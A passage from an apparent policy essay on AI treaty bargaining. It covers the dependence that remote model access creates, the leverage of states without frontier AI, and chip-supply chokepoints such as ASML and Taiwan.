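### Access that someone can switch off

A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a country in seconds. Losing a supply of nuclear fuel takes longer to have an effect, because a reactor usually runs for a year or more between refuellings and its operator can store fuel. A hospital in Nairobi that used an American company's hosted model to read scans could not build up a similar reserve.

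Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states might break their promises and leave recipients more dependent than before. A supplier could set terms that prevent independence, such as requiring a country to use one company's cloud services or forbidding it to build a competing model. It could also threaten to withdraw access unless the country supported it on something unrelated, like a UN vote.

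| What Kenya receives | What it keeps if the supplier stops |
|---|---|
| Use of a model on foreign servers | Nothing |
| A downloadable model | The model, though not later versions |
| Time on a foreign data centre | Whatever it has already trained or learned |
| Chips in its own data centre | The chips, until they are out of date |
| A share of revenue | What it has already bought or built |

Frontier states will be most reluctant to give lasting benefits. Safety is a fair reason to prefer remote access, but a state that can cut off access for safety can just as easily do so to coerce the recipient, and the recipient can't tell in advance how that power will be used.

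Remote access is a benefit while it lasts, but states become dependent on it once their hospitals and ministries can't function without it. This dependence is worse when there are fewer alternatives. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* recommends open standards and workloads that users can move to another provider. A treaty could also require a year's notice before a supplier withdraws access, limit immediate cut-offs to stated safety emergencies, and let a body outside the supplier's control review those cut-offs.

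Rivalry between suppliers would also help these states. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) observe in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that competition between the United States and China strongly influences how AI's benefits spread. Kenya can now turn to Chinese models if American ones become too expensive or come with too many conditions. A treaty run jointly by Washington and Beijing might weaken that protection, because the two main suppliers would share an interest in making other states comply.

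### What these states could withhold

Most states without frontier AI can bargain mainly by withholding their signatures, which gives them strong leverage only if the treaty has to be global. A country that stayed out could host a data centre for companies avoiding the treaty's limit. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite work suggesting that guaranteed benefits can persuade weaker states to drop out of an AI race, so frontier states have some reason to offer such benefits. But a poor country without chips or much electricity is unlikely to host a frontier project, so Malawi has less leverage than Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have money and energy.

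States without frontier AI could also use access to their markets as leverage. Trager, Harack and Reuel (2023) propose an international scheme to certify whole jurisdictions against AI safety standards. Certified states would restrict AI-related imports from uncertified states and exports of specialised hardware to them. In principle, India and Brazil could likewise refuse AI products from a frontier state that had broken its promises. This could hurt the frontier state if the lost market were large, especially if several states acted together, but a small state would mainly deprive its own people of the products.

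States without frontier AI could also join the treaty and then refuse any further obligations, as Brazil does under the NPT. An AI treaty would need frequent updates to its inspections and its lists of banned research, so refusals might matter more than in the nuclear case. Refusing works only if updates require consent, which gives these states another reason to negotiate hard over the amendment rules.

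The chip-supplying states have more lasting leverage than Kenya, which can withhold its signature only once. Frontier states have to keep replacing their chips, so the Netherlands could withhold supplies repeatedly. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean firms make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply essential materials and equipment. Belfield notes that many steps in this supply chain depend on one to three companies, whereas each type of sensitive nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

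But Dutch leverage has limits. Export restrictions don't disable chips already in use, so they would take a year or two to hurt. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea rely on American military protection, and their chip industries rely on American technology. They have mostly used their position to support American export controls on China, and so far have not used it to restrain the United States. China is working hard to replace foreign suppliers. Taiwan has enormous leverage because it manufactures most advanced AI chips, but it might not be a party to the treaty, in which case it would have no vote. Scher and colleagues suggest that it adhere from outside, as it does to the NPT, and accept inspections by special arrangement.

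The chip suppliers might also bargain only for themselves. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may join the council. If the Dutch government were offered a seat, it might well accept and leave Kenya to negotiate alone. A coalition would be stronger if the suppliers made their cooperation conditional on terms for everyone, such as a dated schedule of payments. They have some interest in doing so, because a treaty that most of the world resents would be harder to enforce, and their own companies would lose sales to smugglers.

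Whatever leverage these states have is greatest before they sign. Emery-Xu and colleagues think verified limits are easiest to agree on before any country has pulled far ahead, and the same is true of what other states get in return. In 1995 the non-nuclear-weapon states gave up their last strong source of leverage for promises about the future. States without frontier AI would do better to insist on receiving some of the money, computing centres and votes on the day the limit takes effect.
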